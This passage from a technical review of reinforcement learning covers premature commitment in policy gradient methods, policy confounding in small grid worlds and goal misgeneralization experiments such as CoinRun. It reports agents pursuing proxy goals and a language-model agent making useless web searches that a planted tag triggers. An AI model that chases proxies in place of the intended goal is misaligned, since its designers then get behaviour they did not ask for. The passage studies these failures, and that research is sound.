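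Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a standard computer model of how people learn categories. The model fell into the trap when it could learn to ignore features and received feedback only on the bees it approached. When it received feedback on the same number of randomly chosen trials, it developed no bias. The bias therefore came from which bees the feedback covered, not from how little feedback there was. This matters for the robot because its thousands of shifts provide plenty of data, but nearly all of it is about the corridor.

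In further experiments in *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), people kept falling into the trap despite several measures that should have helped them. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies in which preschoolers and early school-age children explored more than adults in a task with such a trap, and learned its true structure better.

### Commitment from sampled updates

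Policy gradient methods do not keep a table of averages, but chance can trap them too. In practice the learner picks an option a, sees its reward and updates its parameters from that single sample or a small batch:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\big(r(a)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes option a more likely. The algorithm subtracts the baseline, b, from every reward. Over many samples the effect of b cancels out, and researchers usually choose it to make the updates less noisy. In a single update, however, a becomes more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if its reward is below b. If b is lower than every reward, any option the learner tries becomes more likely. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*.

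The risk of settling on one option too early is greatest with natural policy gradient, which rescales updates and escapes plateaus quickly when the gradient is exact. With sampled updates, it adds η(r − b)/π(a) to the score of the chosen option and leaves the other scores alone, where η is the step size, r the reward, b the baseline and π(a) the probability of the chosen option. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for the corridor and careful room cleaning, with a step size of 1 and no baseline. If its first shift is in the corridor, the probability of choosing the rooms falls from 0.5 to 0.23. A second corridor shift lowers it to 0.12, and each one after that cuts it by almost half. The probability that the robot never enters a room is the product of its probabilities of staying out on every shift, about 0.29. This can happen even though every reward it receives is correct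 and the rooms are no harder than the corridor.

Chung and colleagues proved that a learner can settle on the worse option in a bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and any negative baseline. In 100 simulated runs with a baseline of −1, the share that ended on the worse option rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

Noise alone does not explain the failures. On a bandit with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0, the researchers tested baselines half a point above and half a point below the value that gives the least noisy updates. These two baselines produce equally noisy updates, but all fifteen runs with the higher one reached the best option, while some with the lower one settled on the option worth 0.7. Even the least noisy baseline left some runs stuck, because it can lie below 0.7, and then each choice of the 0.7 option makes that option more likely. A baseline between the two highest rewards guarantees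 success. For the robot, 0.8 would work, since every shift in the corridor would then earn less than the baseline. But choosing 0.8 requires already knowing that more than 0.6 is available.

The theory covers only bandits, but a test on a task with several steps gave similar results. An agent started in one corner room of a four-room grid. The two neighbouring rooms had goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room had one worth 1. With low baselines, the agent's behaviour became predictable sooner, and it tended to get stuck on worse policies. With the lowest baseline, it reached no goal. With high baselines, it earned more but did not fully settle on the best route.

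### When sampled updates do reach the best option

Whether a learner can get stuck for ever depends on how fast the probability of the alternatives shrinks while it keeps choosing the same thing. If p_t is the probability of the rooms after t corridor shifts in a row, the robot never enters a room with probability

$$\prod_{t}(1-p_t)$$

This product is positive if the sum of the p_t is finite and zero if it is infinite. The sum is finite when p_t halves at every shift. With ordinary policy gradient without a baseline, each corridor shift lowers p_t by an amount proportional to p_t², so p_t falls only like 1/t. The sum is then infinite, and the robot is certain to try the rooms again at some point. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this with the committal rate, which it takes from an earlier paper. If the learner keeps picking the same option forever,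 the rate is the largest power α for which the total probability of the other options shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. A rate above 1 means the learner has a positive chance of never trying another option.

Chung and colleagues proved that ordinary policy gradient converges to the better option in their bandit with rewards of 1 and 0. In practice, runs with a negative baseline could still stay near the worse option for a long time, so learning can be slow, as it is with the exact gradient, but it does not get stuck permanently. Chung and colleagues also proved that natural policy gradient converges with any bounded baseline if a separate behaviour policy collects the data, the standard correction for such data is applied, and the smallest probability that the behaviour policy gives any option falls more slowly than 1/√t. A robot that picks a job at random in one shift out of twenty would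 meet the last condition.

On-policy natural policy gradient can also work. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves that it reaches the best policy if the baseline is the policy's own average reward and each option always gives the same reward. Subtracting that average turns the reward into the advantage. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, shows that an action's advantage has the probability of not taking that action as a factor, so habitual actions get small updates. For the robot with two options, the corridor's advantage is slightly negative whenever the rooms have any probability, so a corridor shift never makes the robot more likely to choose the corridor. But this requires the robot to know its true average reward. If it estimates the average from recent shifts that were all in the corridor, it gets 0.6, so the corridor's advantage is zero and the policy doesn't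 change.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, found that older data can speed up the escape. Their learner collects data with the current policy, trains on it for many steps and only then collects more. If each round of training fits the data fully, it multiplies each option's probability by its reward and rescales. The odds of choosing the rooms over the corridor then grow by a factor of 1/0.6 per round, so a robot that starts with a 0.001 probability of choosing the rooms needs 14 rounds to choose both equally often. The proofs assume unlimited samples. A batch of 100 shifts from that robot would contain no careful room cleaning nine times out of ten, and training hard on such a batch would make the robot choose the rooms even less often.

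### Acting on a mistake often exposes it

A learner that cannot act on its own estimates may do much worse than one that collects its own data, despite the drawbacks of self-collected data described so far. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on Atari games. Each agent used a network to estimate the value of each action and took the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. The active agent played the games and generated the data. The passive agent trained on the same data in the same order, but it started from different random weights and played only when the researchers measured its score.

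The passive agents generally learned poorly from data that was enough for their active partners. The active and passive agents disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of the states that the active agent visited, on average over 57 games. Training longer on the same data did not help, and extra updates made the passive agent worse. In another version, the researchers copied an agent partway through training, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's later play. The copy started with the same skill, but its score collapsed in all but the easiest games.

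Ostrovski and colleagues trace this mainly to actions that the active agent rarely takes. A network has little data on these actions, so it can easily overrate some of them. An active agent that overrates an action takes it, sees the poor result and corrects its estimate, but a passive agent keeps the error until it is allowed to play. In support of this explanation, the gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and vanished at 50%.

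This is good evidence that self-collected experience corrects overestimates. It provides little evidence about underestimates, because the experiment scores the passive agent against the active one, and that comparison can't detect a better way to play that both agents miss. According to the paper, agents correct overestimates by doing what looks best and underestimates by exploring.

Interaction can also correct a learner's mistake about what matters in a situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. A network learns to drive from video showing the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly by watching the light. When it drives the car itself, it brakes only if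 the light is already on, so it never starts braking. The recordings can't reveal this mistake, but it shows up when the network is driving and fails to brake for a pedestrian.

The researchers reproduced the problem by showing the imitator the expert's previous action. In the video game Pong, this made the imitator better at predicting the expert's actions in new recordings but worse at playing. They then trained one network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets and used the total reward of each episode to choose which inputs to keep. On two simulated control tasks, this identified the true causes of the expert's actions in tens of episodes. A standard imitation method that also interacts with its environment needed about 1,500 episodes on one of them.

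The correction was easy for two reasons. The brake-light mistake, unlike the robot's preference for the corridor, leads directly to situations that punish it. The researchers also deliberately ran many different policies, starting with all subsets equally likely, whereas an ordinary agent would have kept to the one that looked best. The method also needs inputs that separate the relevant facts, and its results got worse when de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of one task. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the tests used simplified environments with the misleading input added by hand. It addresses the case where the previous action is the misleading input, using only recordings. Interaction is therefore not always necessary if the designers already know what is misleading the learner.

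### Asking an expert along the way

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical account of what interaction adds to imitation learning. Their learner acts in the environment without seeing rewards and can ask an expert what to do in the states it reaches. The usual argument for asking is that small errors take an imitator into states missing from the recordings, where it makes larger errors. Earlier work found that the advantage of asking disappears if the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly, which a small network copying a large one usually cannot do.

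The analysis starts from an identity for the difference in return between the expert E and the learner's policy π:

$$J(E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{h}\sum_{s} d^{\pi}_h(s)\sum_a\big[E(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big]\,Q^{E}_h(s,a)$$

Here h counts the steps of an episode, and d is the learner's state visitation distribution at step h. Q is the expert's value function, the total reward from taking action a in a given state and then following the expert. The sum is over states the learner visits, so the expert's advice matters in exactly those states.

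Viano and colleagues use this to build an algorithm that needs only a network able to represent the expert's value function, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. The algorithm learns the policy one step of the episode at a time, in order. At each step, the policy for earlier steps is already fixed, which also fixes the distribution of states in which the algorithm asks for advice. They also prove that, under the same assumption, the data needed by any method using only recordings must grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the possible expert policies. In their experiments, the new algorithm beat methods that learn from recordings, as well as an interactive method that copies the expert's actions directly. Its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

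The identity separates the robot's missed gain from its unseen loss. At the start of a shift the robot stands in the corridor, where a human expert would open a door. Asking the expert once at that point reveals the missed gain of 0.4, even if the robot has never entered a room, because the expert can recommend an action the robot has not tried, while a reward only rates actions the robot has taken. The carpets do not appear in the sum until the robot goes through a door. Until then nobody asks the expert about them, so whatever the robot would do on them remains uncorrected.

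## How a settled policy creates the correlation a proxy relies on

The cleaning robot settles in the corridor before it has learned anything about carpets. An agent can also learn the right rule, earn full reward with it, and then lose it as training continues. Once the agent finds a good way to do a task, it keeps repeating it, so facts that are unconnected in the environment start to occur together. Its network can then use one fact in place of the other. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. The agent's own policy is the confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither affects the other, as illness makes people both visit a doctor and miss work.

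### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then has to walk to the right, where one side has a green exit and the other a purple exit. The exit that matches the signal gives a reward of +1, the other gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its network receives a stack of recent observations, so it can remember the signal.

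While the agent is still exploring, it has to remember the signal because it may reach the far end by any route. After some training, it finds a shortest path to each exit. It immediately moves up to the top path when the signal is green and down to the bottom path when it is purple. From then on, its location reveals the signal, so "take the exit on my side" earns the same reward as "take the exit of the signalled colour". The two rules differ only if the agent is on the top path after a purple signal or the bottom path after a green one, and its policy never takes it there.

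The less often the agent ends up on the wrong side, the less reward it gains by remembering the signal. Suppose it ends up there in a share w of its episodes. A network that goes by location alone takes the wrong exit in those episodes and gets −1 instead of +1, so remembering the signal adds an average of 2w per episode. For an agent that wanders at random, w is about one half and the memory adds about one point. At w = 0.01 it adds 0.02, and at w = 0 it adds nothing. The agents in this experiment collected 128 steps between updates, or about sixteen episodes of eight steps, so at w = 0.01 only about one update in seven would include any episode on the wrong side.

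Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and tested them in a version of the maze with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice makes the agent slip from the top path to the bottom one, or from the bottom to the top. The agent could have taken either path in the original maze, but the trained agents could no longer choose the correct exit.

To check whether the agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers gave the network the same ten observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the colour swapped, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps it made a large difference near the exit, where the choice matters, so the agent had learned the intended rule. That effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and gone after 100,000. Over the same period, the signal became increasingly important at the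 first step, where the agent picks its path.

### Seeing and doing

The formal definition depends on the difference between observing something and bringing it about. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain this difference in their survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* using scurvy, a disease sailors got from a lack of vitamin C. The probability of health among sailors who happen to eat fruit is written P(health | fruit). The probability of health if somebody made every sailor eat fruit is written P(health | do(fruit)), where the do-operator marks the intervention. The two can differ, for instance if officers eat more fruit and are also healthier for other reasons.

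Let s be the agent's state, including whatever it has observed earlier in the episode, and let Φ(s) be the part of it that the network uses. Researchers call Φ a state representation. Write x for the value of Φ at one step and x′ for its value at the next. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some x, x′ and action a,

$$R^{\pi}(x,a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(x),a)$$

or

$$P^{\pi}(x'\mid x,a)\neq P^{\pi}(x'\mid \mathrm{do}(x),a)$$

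The left-hand side of the first line is the reward that follows when the policy has brought the agent into a situation that looks like x. The right-hand side is the reward that follows when somebody places the agent in such a situation, counting every underlying state that looks the same, including those the policy never visits. The second line makes the same comparison for predictions of the next situation. In the maze, let Φ be the location alone. Under the settled policy, arriving at the green exit always brings +1. If somebody places the agent there, the reward is +1 or −1, depending on a signal that Φ leaves out.

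The maze is one case of a general result. To predict rewards and next states everywhere in an environment, an agent needs a minimum amount of information, which in the maze is the signal and the location. An agent whose policy visits only part of the environment may need less. Suau and colleagues prove by contradiction that whenever it does, the policy confounds the smaller representation. If observing the values in that representation and setting them by intervention gave the same predictions, the representation would work in every state, visited or not, and the information it leaves out would not have been part of the minimum.

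The corridor has a similar effect on the cleaning robot. Suppose the robot has a sensor that tells bare floor from carpet. The corridor floor is always bare, so a network that ignores the sensor predicts the robot's rewards there as well as one that uses it. If the robot had once learned to lift its brush on carpet, its rewards in the corridor would do nothing to maintain that skill.

A policy can also make irrelevant information sufficient for choosing actions. In another of their examples, the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding certain cells, and it sees its location and a clock. If it always starts in the same place and takes the same route, the clock alone determines the best next move. Suau and colleagues see the same pattern in earlier work on video games, in which agents relied on the game timer or background clouds.

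### Correlations that come from the designer

Langosco and colleagues built a misleading correlation into their coin game, and it would hold even for an agent that moved at random. In the Frozen T-Maze, a reliable correlation between the agent's location and the signal appears only once the agent has become good at the task, so somebody who inspected the maze beforehand for misleading cues would find none.

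Language-model agents can also pick up planted cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where a code interpreter helps. In one run they put a tag that looks like a web-index entry on every factual question. When they then added the tag to school mathematics problems, where searching is useless, the model went from searching on 0.9% of problems to searching on 40.1%, while its accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without the tag, 83.0% with it). A reward based only on the final answer therefore did little to discourage the habit. The effect appeared only for the tool that the model had learned to use well.

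In that experiment the researchers could remove the correlation by editing the dataset, because the tag was on the same questions whatever the model did. They could also discourage the useless searches directly. A penalty of 0.5 for each tool call that another model judged unnecessary brought the effect close to zero. With policy confounding, there is no dataset to edit in advance, because the agent generates the data and the correlation together.

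### Training past the right rule

Suau and colleagues ran the comparison in three grid worlds: the Frozen T-Maze, Key2Door and Diversion. In Key2Door, the agent must pick up a key near one end of a corridor and carry it to a door at the other. The agent sees only its location, so it has to remember whether it has the key. During training it always starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it nears the door. In the test it starts close to the door without the key. Diversion needs no memory. The agent sees its column and its row, but its best route stays in the top row, so it can ignore the row. In the test, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row.

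They compared on-policy PPO with DQN (deep Q-network), an off-policy method that chooses actions by their estimated value and trains from a replay buffer, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. In all three worlds, PPO's return in the test version first rose with its training return, then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN stayed optimal in both versions long after it had converged.

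Further training therefore made the PPO agents worse. The best time to stop was soon after they had learned the task, but a designer could not have known this from the training return. PPO already included a small entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.01, which did not prevent the decline.

DQN's advantage depended on how much old experience it kept. A replay buffer normally discards its oldest experience first. With room for 100,000 experiences, DQN did well in the Frozen T-Maze test, but with room for only 10,000 its test return declined. The other two grid worlds gave similar results. The agent acted partly at random for the first 20,000 steps and never at random after that, so after step 30,000 a 10,000-step buffer held nothing from the exploratory phase. The published settings suggest that a run lasted about 100,000 steps. If so, the larger buffer never discarded anything, and the experiment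 shows that keeping all the experience protects the agent. In a much longer run, the larger buffer would also fill up with the settled policy's experience.

Continued randomness substituted for a large buffer. DQN's test performance in the Frozen T-Maze held up even with the small buffer when the agent kept taking a random action 10% of the time. PPO's randomness is harder to fix at a given rate, so the researchers changed the environment to replace the agent's choice with a random action 20% of the time. The test return then no longer fell after convergence. With 20% random actions, an eight-step episode contains 1.6 random moves on average, which often take the agent off its usual path, so it needs the signal to recover.

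Added noise also helped in Diversion but failed in Key2Door, probably because the Key2Door agent needs more wrong moves to reach a situation that would test its habit. A slip or two puts the maze agent on the wrong side, and one step down takes the Diversion agent into the other row. The Key2Door agent has to make several wrong moves in a row at the start to end up near the door without the key. In his 2025 paper on the advantage function, Suau calculated how often this happens in a seven-cell version with only two actions, left and right. If random moves override 20% of a perfect policy's actions, the agent still makes the best move 90% of the time, and it has the key on more than 99.9% of its visits to the cell next to the door.

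Designers can add only so much noise. Suau and colleagues point out that enough noise changes which policy is best. For example, a cleaning robot that moves randomly at every fifth step should keep well away from carpets, even if it knows exactly how to clean around them. They also note that safety-critical applications restrict exploration.

### Why the habit strengthens itself

A memory that is worth nothing could in principle stay in the network unused. To explain why it disappears, Suau looked at the quantity that multiplies each update. In the simplest policy gradient methods this is Q(s, a), the average return after taking action a in state s, while many others use the advantage. Habitual actions, as described earlier, have small advantages, and Suau's theorem extends this to an agent that cannot tell some states apart:

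$$A_{\Phi}(s,a)=\big(1-P^{\pi}(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\big)$$

Here P is the probability that, among the moments that look the same to the agent, the true state is s and the action is a. Q̃ is the average return over the other state-action pairs that look the same. If the agent nearly always has the key when it is next to the door, and nearly always moves right from there, P is close to one and the advantage is close to zero.

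Suau works this out for an agent that is in the cell next to the door in Key2Door and whose representation contains only its location. The figures below are for moving right, which opens the door if the agent has the key and earns nothing otherwise.

| Probability of the best action | Share of visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
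|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The raw return is 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. Training on raw returns therefore pushes the agent towards "right" at full strength on almost every visit, however settled the habit already is. Because the network shares parameters between similar situations, this also makes "right" more likely when there is no key. In the rare episode in which the agent moves right without the key, the return is 0, so the update is zero and does not directly counteract the habit. If the agent trains on the advantage instead, routine successes hardly change the policy, while a rare failure produces a strong correction.

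As with any baseline, the subtraction makes a difference only because the agent learns from samples.

Suau tested PPO and the simpler REINFORCE algorithm in the same three grid worlds, again with ten seeds. Agents trained on raw returns did poorly in the test versions, while those trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions. The swapped-signal check showed that, after 100,000 steps in the Frozen T-Maze, the raw-return agent used the signal only at the start, while the advantage agent used it throughout.

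The raw-return agent's routes became more and more predictable, whereas the advantage agent kept taking a variety of equally short routes. Its data therefore kept including situations in which location does not reveal the signal. This variety may explain the maze result as much as the smaller updates do. In either case, the advantage mainly prevents the agent from losing what it learned while it was still exploring, and it cannot correct behaviour in situations the agent has never entered.

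PPO normally trains on advantages, so the theorem seems to conflict with the earlier failures. Suau suspects the cause is normalisation. Most versions of PPO normalise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If nearly every advantage in the batch is close to zero, the division makes them large again and undoes the scaling. In Key2Door, agents did well in the test without normalisation and failed with it. Larger batches helped the raw-return agents in Key2Door and Diversion, presumably because a larger batch is more likely to include the rare cases, but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

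These results come from the same three environments, which the researchers built to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about larger ones. The theorem also assumes that the agent estimates Q at least partly from the returns it actually receives. If a network estimates Q from the same reduced representation, the estimate leaves out the same information and the theorem no longer holds in this form.

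### Taking over from another agent

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) provide evidence from larger tasks in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*. They trained simulated robots to walk or run, using four bodies, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, and four algorithms. They trained ten agents for each combination, or 160 in all. Each agent then took over in the middle of a successful run by another agent that had learned the same task independently. The researchers chose the starting points by recording 200 runs per agent, keeping the 100 with the highest return and picking five states from each. An agent passed if it continued for a set number of steps without falling over.

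Most agents had far more trouble with these states than the agents that had produced them. Humanoids trained with PPO failed from 81.6% of the states that other PPO humanoids had reached, while the agents that had reached those states failed from only 3.9% of them. For SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy method that rewards randomness in the policy, the rates were 38.0% and 0.9%. Failure rates varied widely between individual agents. The four-legged Ant, which is hard to tip over, failed from 2% to 10% of the states.

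There was almost no overlap between the states that six of the best humanoid agents visited, even when the agents were trained with the same algorithm. Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in its own fixed posture. An agent that takes over from another has to move from the other agent's posture into its own without falling, and it gets little practice at this in its own runs.

Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding, since an agent that always holds one posture can ignore information it would need in others. That is plausible, but the relay test cannot show it, because the humanoids may never have known how to run from other postures. The maze agents, by contrast, demonstrably learned to use the signal and then stopped using it. A humanoid that falls over is also not an example of goal misgeneralization, because it is not competently pursuing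 any goal. The relay test does show that an agent's return can look excellent when it has mastered only a narrow range of situations, even in tasks much larger than a grid world.

Lan and colleagues propose a remedy called self-trajectory augmentation. During training, the agent stores states from which it went on to do well over the next 50 steps, and it starts some episodes from one of these states. To choose one, it draws a few candidates at random and takes the one with the lowest current value estimate. This picks out situations that the agent used to handle well and now rates poorly.

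With SAC, self-trajectory augmentation cut the humanoid's failure rate on other SAC agents' states from 38.0% to 5.8% without reducing its ordinary return. Choosing stored states at random lowered it only to 19.7%. Starting from states that 16 other trained agents had reached takes more computation and lowered the rate to 13.2%, though it worked better than self-trajectory augmentation on the simplest body, the hopper. Using states from a single other agent raised the rate to 55.7%, perhaps because the learner adapted too closely to that agent's runs.

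Choosing starting states that the agent now rates poorly improves results, which suggests that some of the failures involve lost skills. The method needs a simulator that can restore an earlier state, and it can return the agent only to places it has already been. A cleaning robot that opened doors in its first week and then stopped could practise in the rooms again, but one that never opened a door would have no stored rooms to start from. Starting an agent in states it has not reached itself is a separate approach.

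### Why acting on the world is not enough

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) makes a respectable case that an agent learning from its own actions should not fall for spurious correlations, because its actions serve as experiments. Someone who only watches can mistake a correlation for an effect. In the paper's hockey example, a player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and half of those shots go in. A coach who cannot see which players are injured might conclude that everybody close to the goal should shoot. But players are injured half the time and never score when injured, so only a quarter of the shots would go in if they all did. The player's health is a confounder for the coach because it affects both the decision to shoot and the result. A player who learns from her own shots knows whether she was healthy, so she does not make this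 mistake.

Schulte and Poupart prove in general that if a learner observes every cause of the actions in its data, the reward it sees after an action in a given situation equals the reward that the action would cause there. An agent that learns from its own behaviour should meet this condition, because it observed whatever it based its actions on. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the related result that a hidden confounder no longer influences the actions once the agent chooses them by its own policy. A later version of Schulte and Poupart's paper, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), states the condition in terms of whether the learner could itself carry out the policy that produced the data.

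The proof is sound, and the Frozen T-Maze agent appears to satisfy its condition because the signal is among its inputs, but the network has stopped using the signal. By the time the agent is near the exits, the signal has already determined which path it took, and it also determines which exit gives the reward. The signal is therefore a common cause of the agent's earlier moves and its reward. Because the agent's representation leaves the signal out, the agent is now in the coach's position, even though nothing was hidden from it.

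If the network still took the signal into account, the theorem would imply that the average reward the agent observes for the green exit, after a purple signal and a walk along the top, equals the reward that this choice would cause. But a settled agent has no such episodes to average, and the theorem guarantees only that the data the agent does collect are unbiased. Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), whom Schulte and Poupart quote, include this limit when they write that on-policy learning estimates causal effects "for the interventions specified by the policy".

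The theorem also concerns the effect of an action, while the definition of policy confounding concerns the effect of being in a place. Deng and colleagues raise a similar objection to the view that on-policy learning is immune. They argue that knowing what an action does is not enough if the agent does not know which features of the situation matter. Their example is a recommender system whose training data always pair the items people click with certain wording. The agent learns to recommend by the wording and fails when the wording changes.

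Random actions work because they break the link between the signal and the path. A random move can throw the agent off the top path whatever the signal is, just as a coin toss can assign a patient to a drug whatever their health. Deng and colleagues describe a related fix by Rezende and colleagues (2020) for agents that learn a partial model of their environment, which predicts only some of what the agent observes. Such a model can overestimate the reward of poor actions, depending on the policy that collected the data. The fix gives the model both the action the agent intended and the one it carried out. This separates the effect of the action from the circumstances that led the agent to choose it, but only if the two actions sometimes differ.

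*Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) describes a different danger, which arises in off-policy learning. Experience from an old policy may not reflect the states the current policy will encounter, so it can suggest misleading connections between actions and outcomes. In the grid worlds, however, old experience protected DQN. These findings can both be true because they concern different errors. Old data can give the agent a wrong picture of its current situations, while data from a settled policy leave out situations the agent no longer visits. The old data are the greater risk for an agent that stays on its usual path, but an agent pushed off that path needs information that only the old data contain.

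## Experiments with agents that learned the wrong goal

The agent in the Frozen T-Maze learned the right rule and then lost it. In the better-known experiments on goal misgeneralization, agents pursued a wrong goal although their reward was correct throughout. What we can learn from these experiments about self-collected data depends on whether training included situations that distinguished the wrong goal from the intended one, and whether the agent's own behaviour led it into them. In several of the most cited cases, training included no such situations.

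### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal. Their main experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for touching a coin, which ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent saw only the game's pixels and trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, too many for it to succeed by memorising moves. When the researchers then put the coin in a random place, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

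"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes pursuit of a wrong goal from a breakdown by testing whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a set of fixed reactions does. In simulated paths through a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading reliably to the target's former location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the judgement for CoinRun rests on watching the agent's behaviour.

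Counting coins is a poor test of whether an agent seeks them, because an agent that runs to the right touches many by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Langosco and colleagues estimated the accidental rate by making the coin invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that rate predicts, so it may have been slightly attracted to the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm and found nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible.

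The original training levels had no situations that distinguished the proxy goal from the intended one, so a supervised learner trained on recordings from them would have faced the same ambiguity. The designers chose the levels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the agent choosing its own data.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. A share of 2% greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares helped more. This is a surprisingly small share, since the agent from the replication would have missed the coin in only about 0.8% of all its levels if 2% of them had been like this. But an agent that runs right in these levels has two advantages that the cleaning robot lacks. First, it passes close to many of the misplaced coins. Sometimes it hits one and gets 10 in the middle of a level, and sometimes it reaches the end and gets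 nothing. Second, the share of levels with randomly placed coins stays at 2% however well the agent learns to run right.

Shah and colleagues instead spread the coin's position evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level in training, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level.

### Two proxies in one network

An agent trained with PPO has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to calculate advantages. Langosco and colleagues used 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, to test what the critic had learned. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they traced which pixels influenced the estimate most, they found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

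They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. An actor that pursued what the critic rated highly would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned "move right" and the critic "be at the wall". The actor and critic share most of their network and had learned from the same experience, but the training levels did not distinguish the two proxies from each other or from the coin.

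The critic assigns a value to every situation, but using those values to infer the agent's goal would have identified the wrong proxy here. Langosco and colleagues note that the mismatch also means an agent could pursue a wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking always improved performance, but agents that decided when to ask based on their internal state did so only after making mistakes, probably because that state does not seem to represent the coin at all. The settled maze agents had also stopped using the signal, but their own route had made its information redundant, whereas in CoinRun the designers had made it redundant.

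### Corners, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues' other experiments also fixed the agent's situations in advance. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went to the corner when the cheese was placed randomly. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, enlarging the region from one training run to the next. The agent got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

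When the cheese could appear anywhere in a larger region near the top right corner, an agent that always went to the exact corner would have missed it in many mazes, and its behaviour would have exposed that proxy. But training in such mazes rewards "find the cheese" and "go to the top right, then look for the cheese" equally. An agent can therefore correct a proxy just enough to fit the situations it meets and keep the rest.

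In a second maze, the researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. They then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. The training reward favoured neither colour nor shape, so it is debatable whether the agent learned the wrong goal, and the answer depends on which of the two the designers had in mind.

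The keys-and-chests task is closer to the robot's problem because its proxy is a means to the reward. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely went after all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display. No key had ever earned it a reward, so in a sense its information about keys had always been correct. But it never experienced a situation in training where collecting another key was a waste of time, because the designers always supplied fewer keys than chests.

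### Monsters that disappear

Shah and colleagues built a world in which the designers decided only how long the agent could collect data. It is a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gets a reward of 1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield instead. The best policy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then collect apples.

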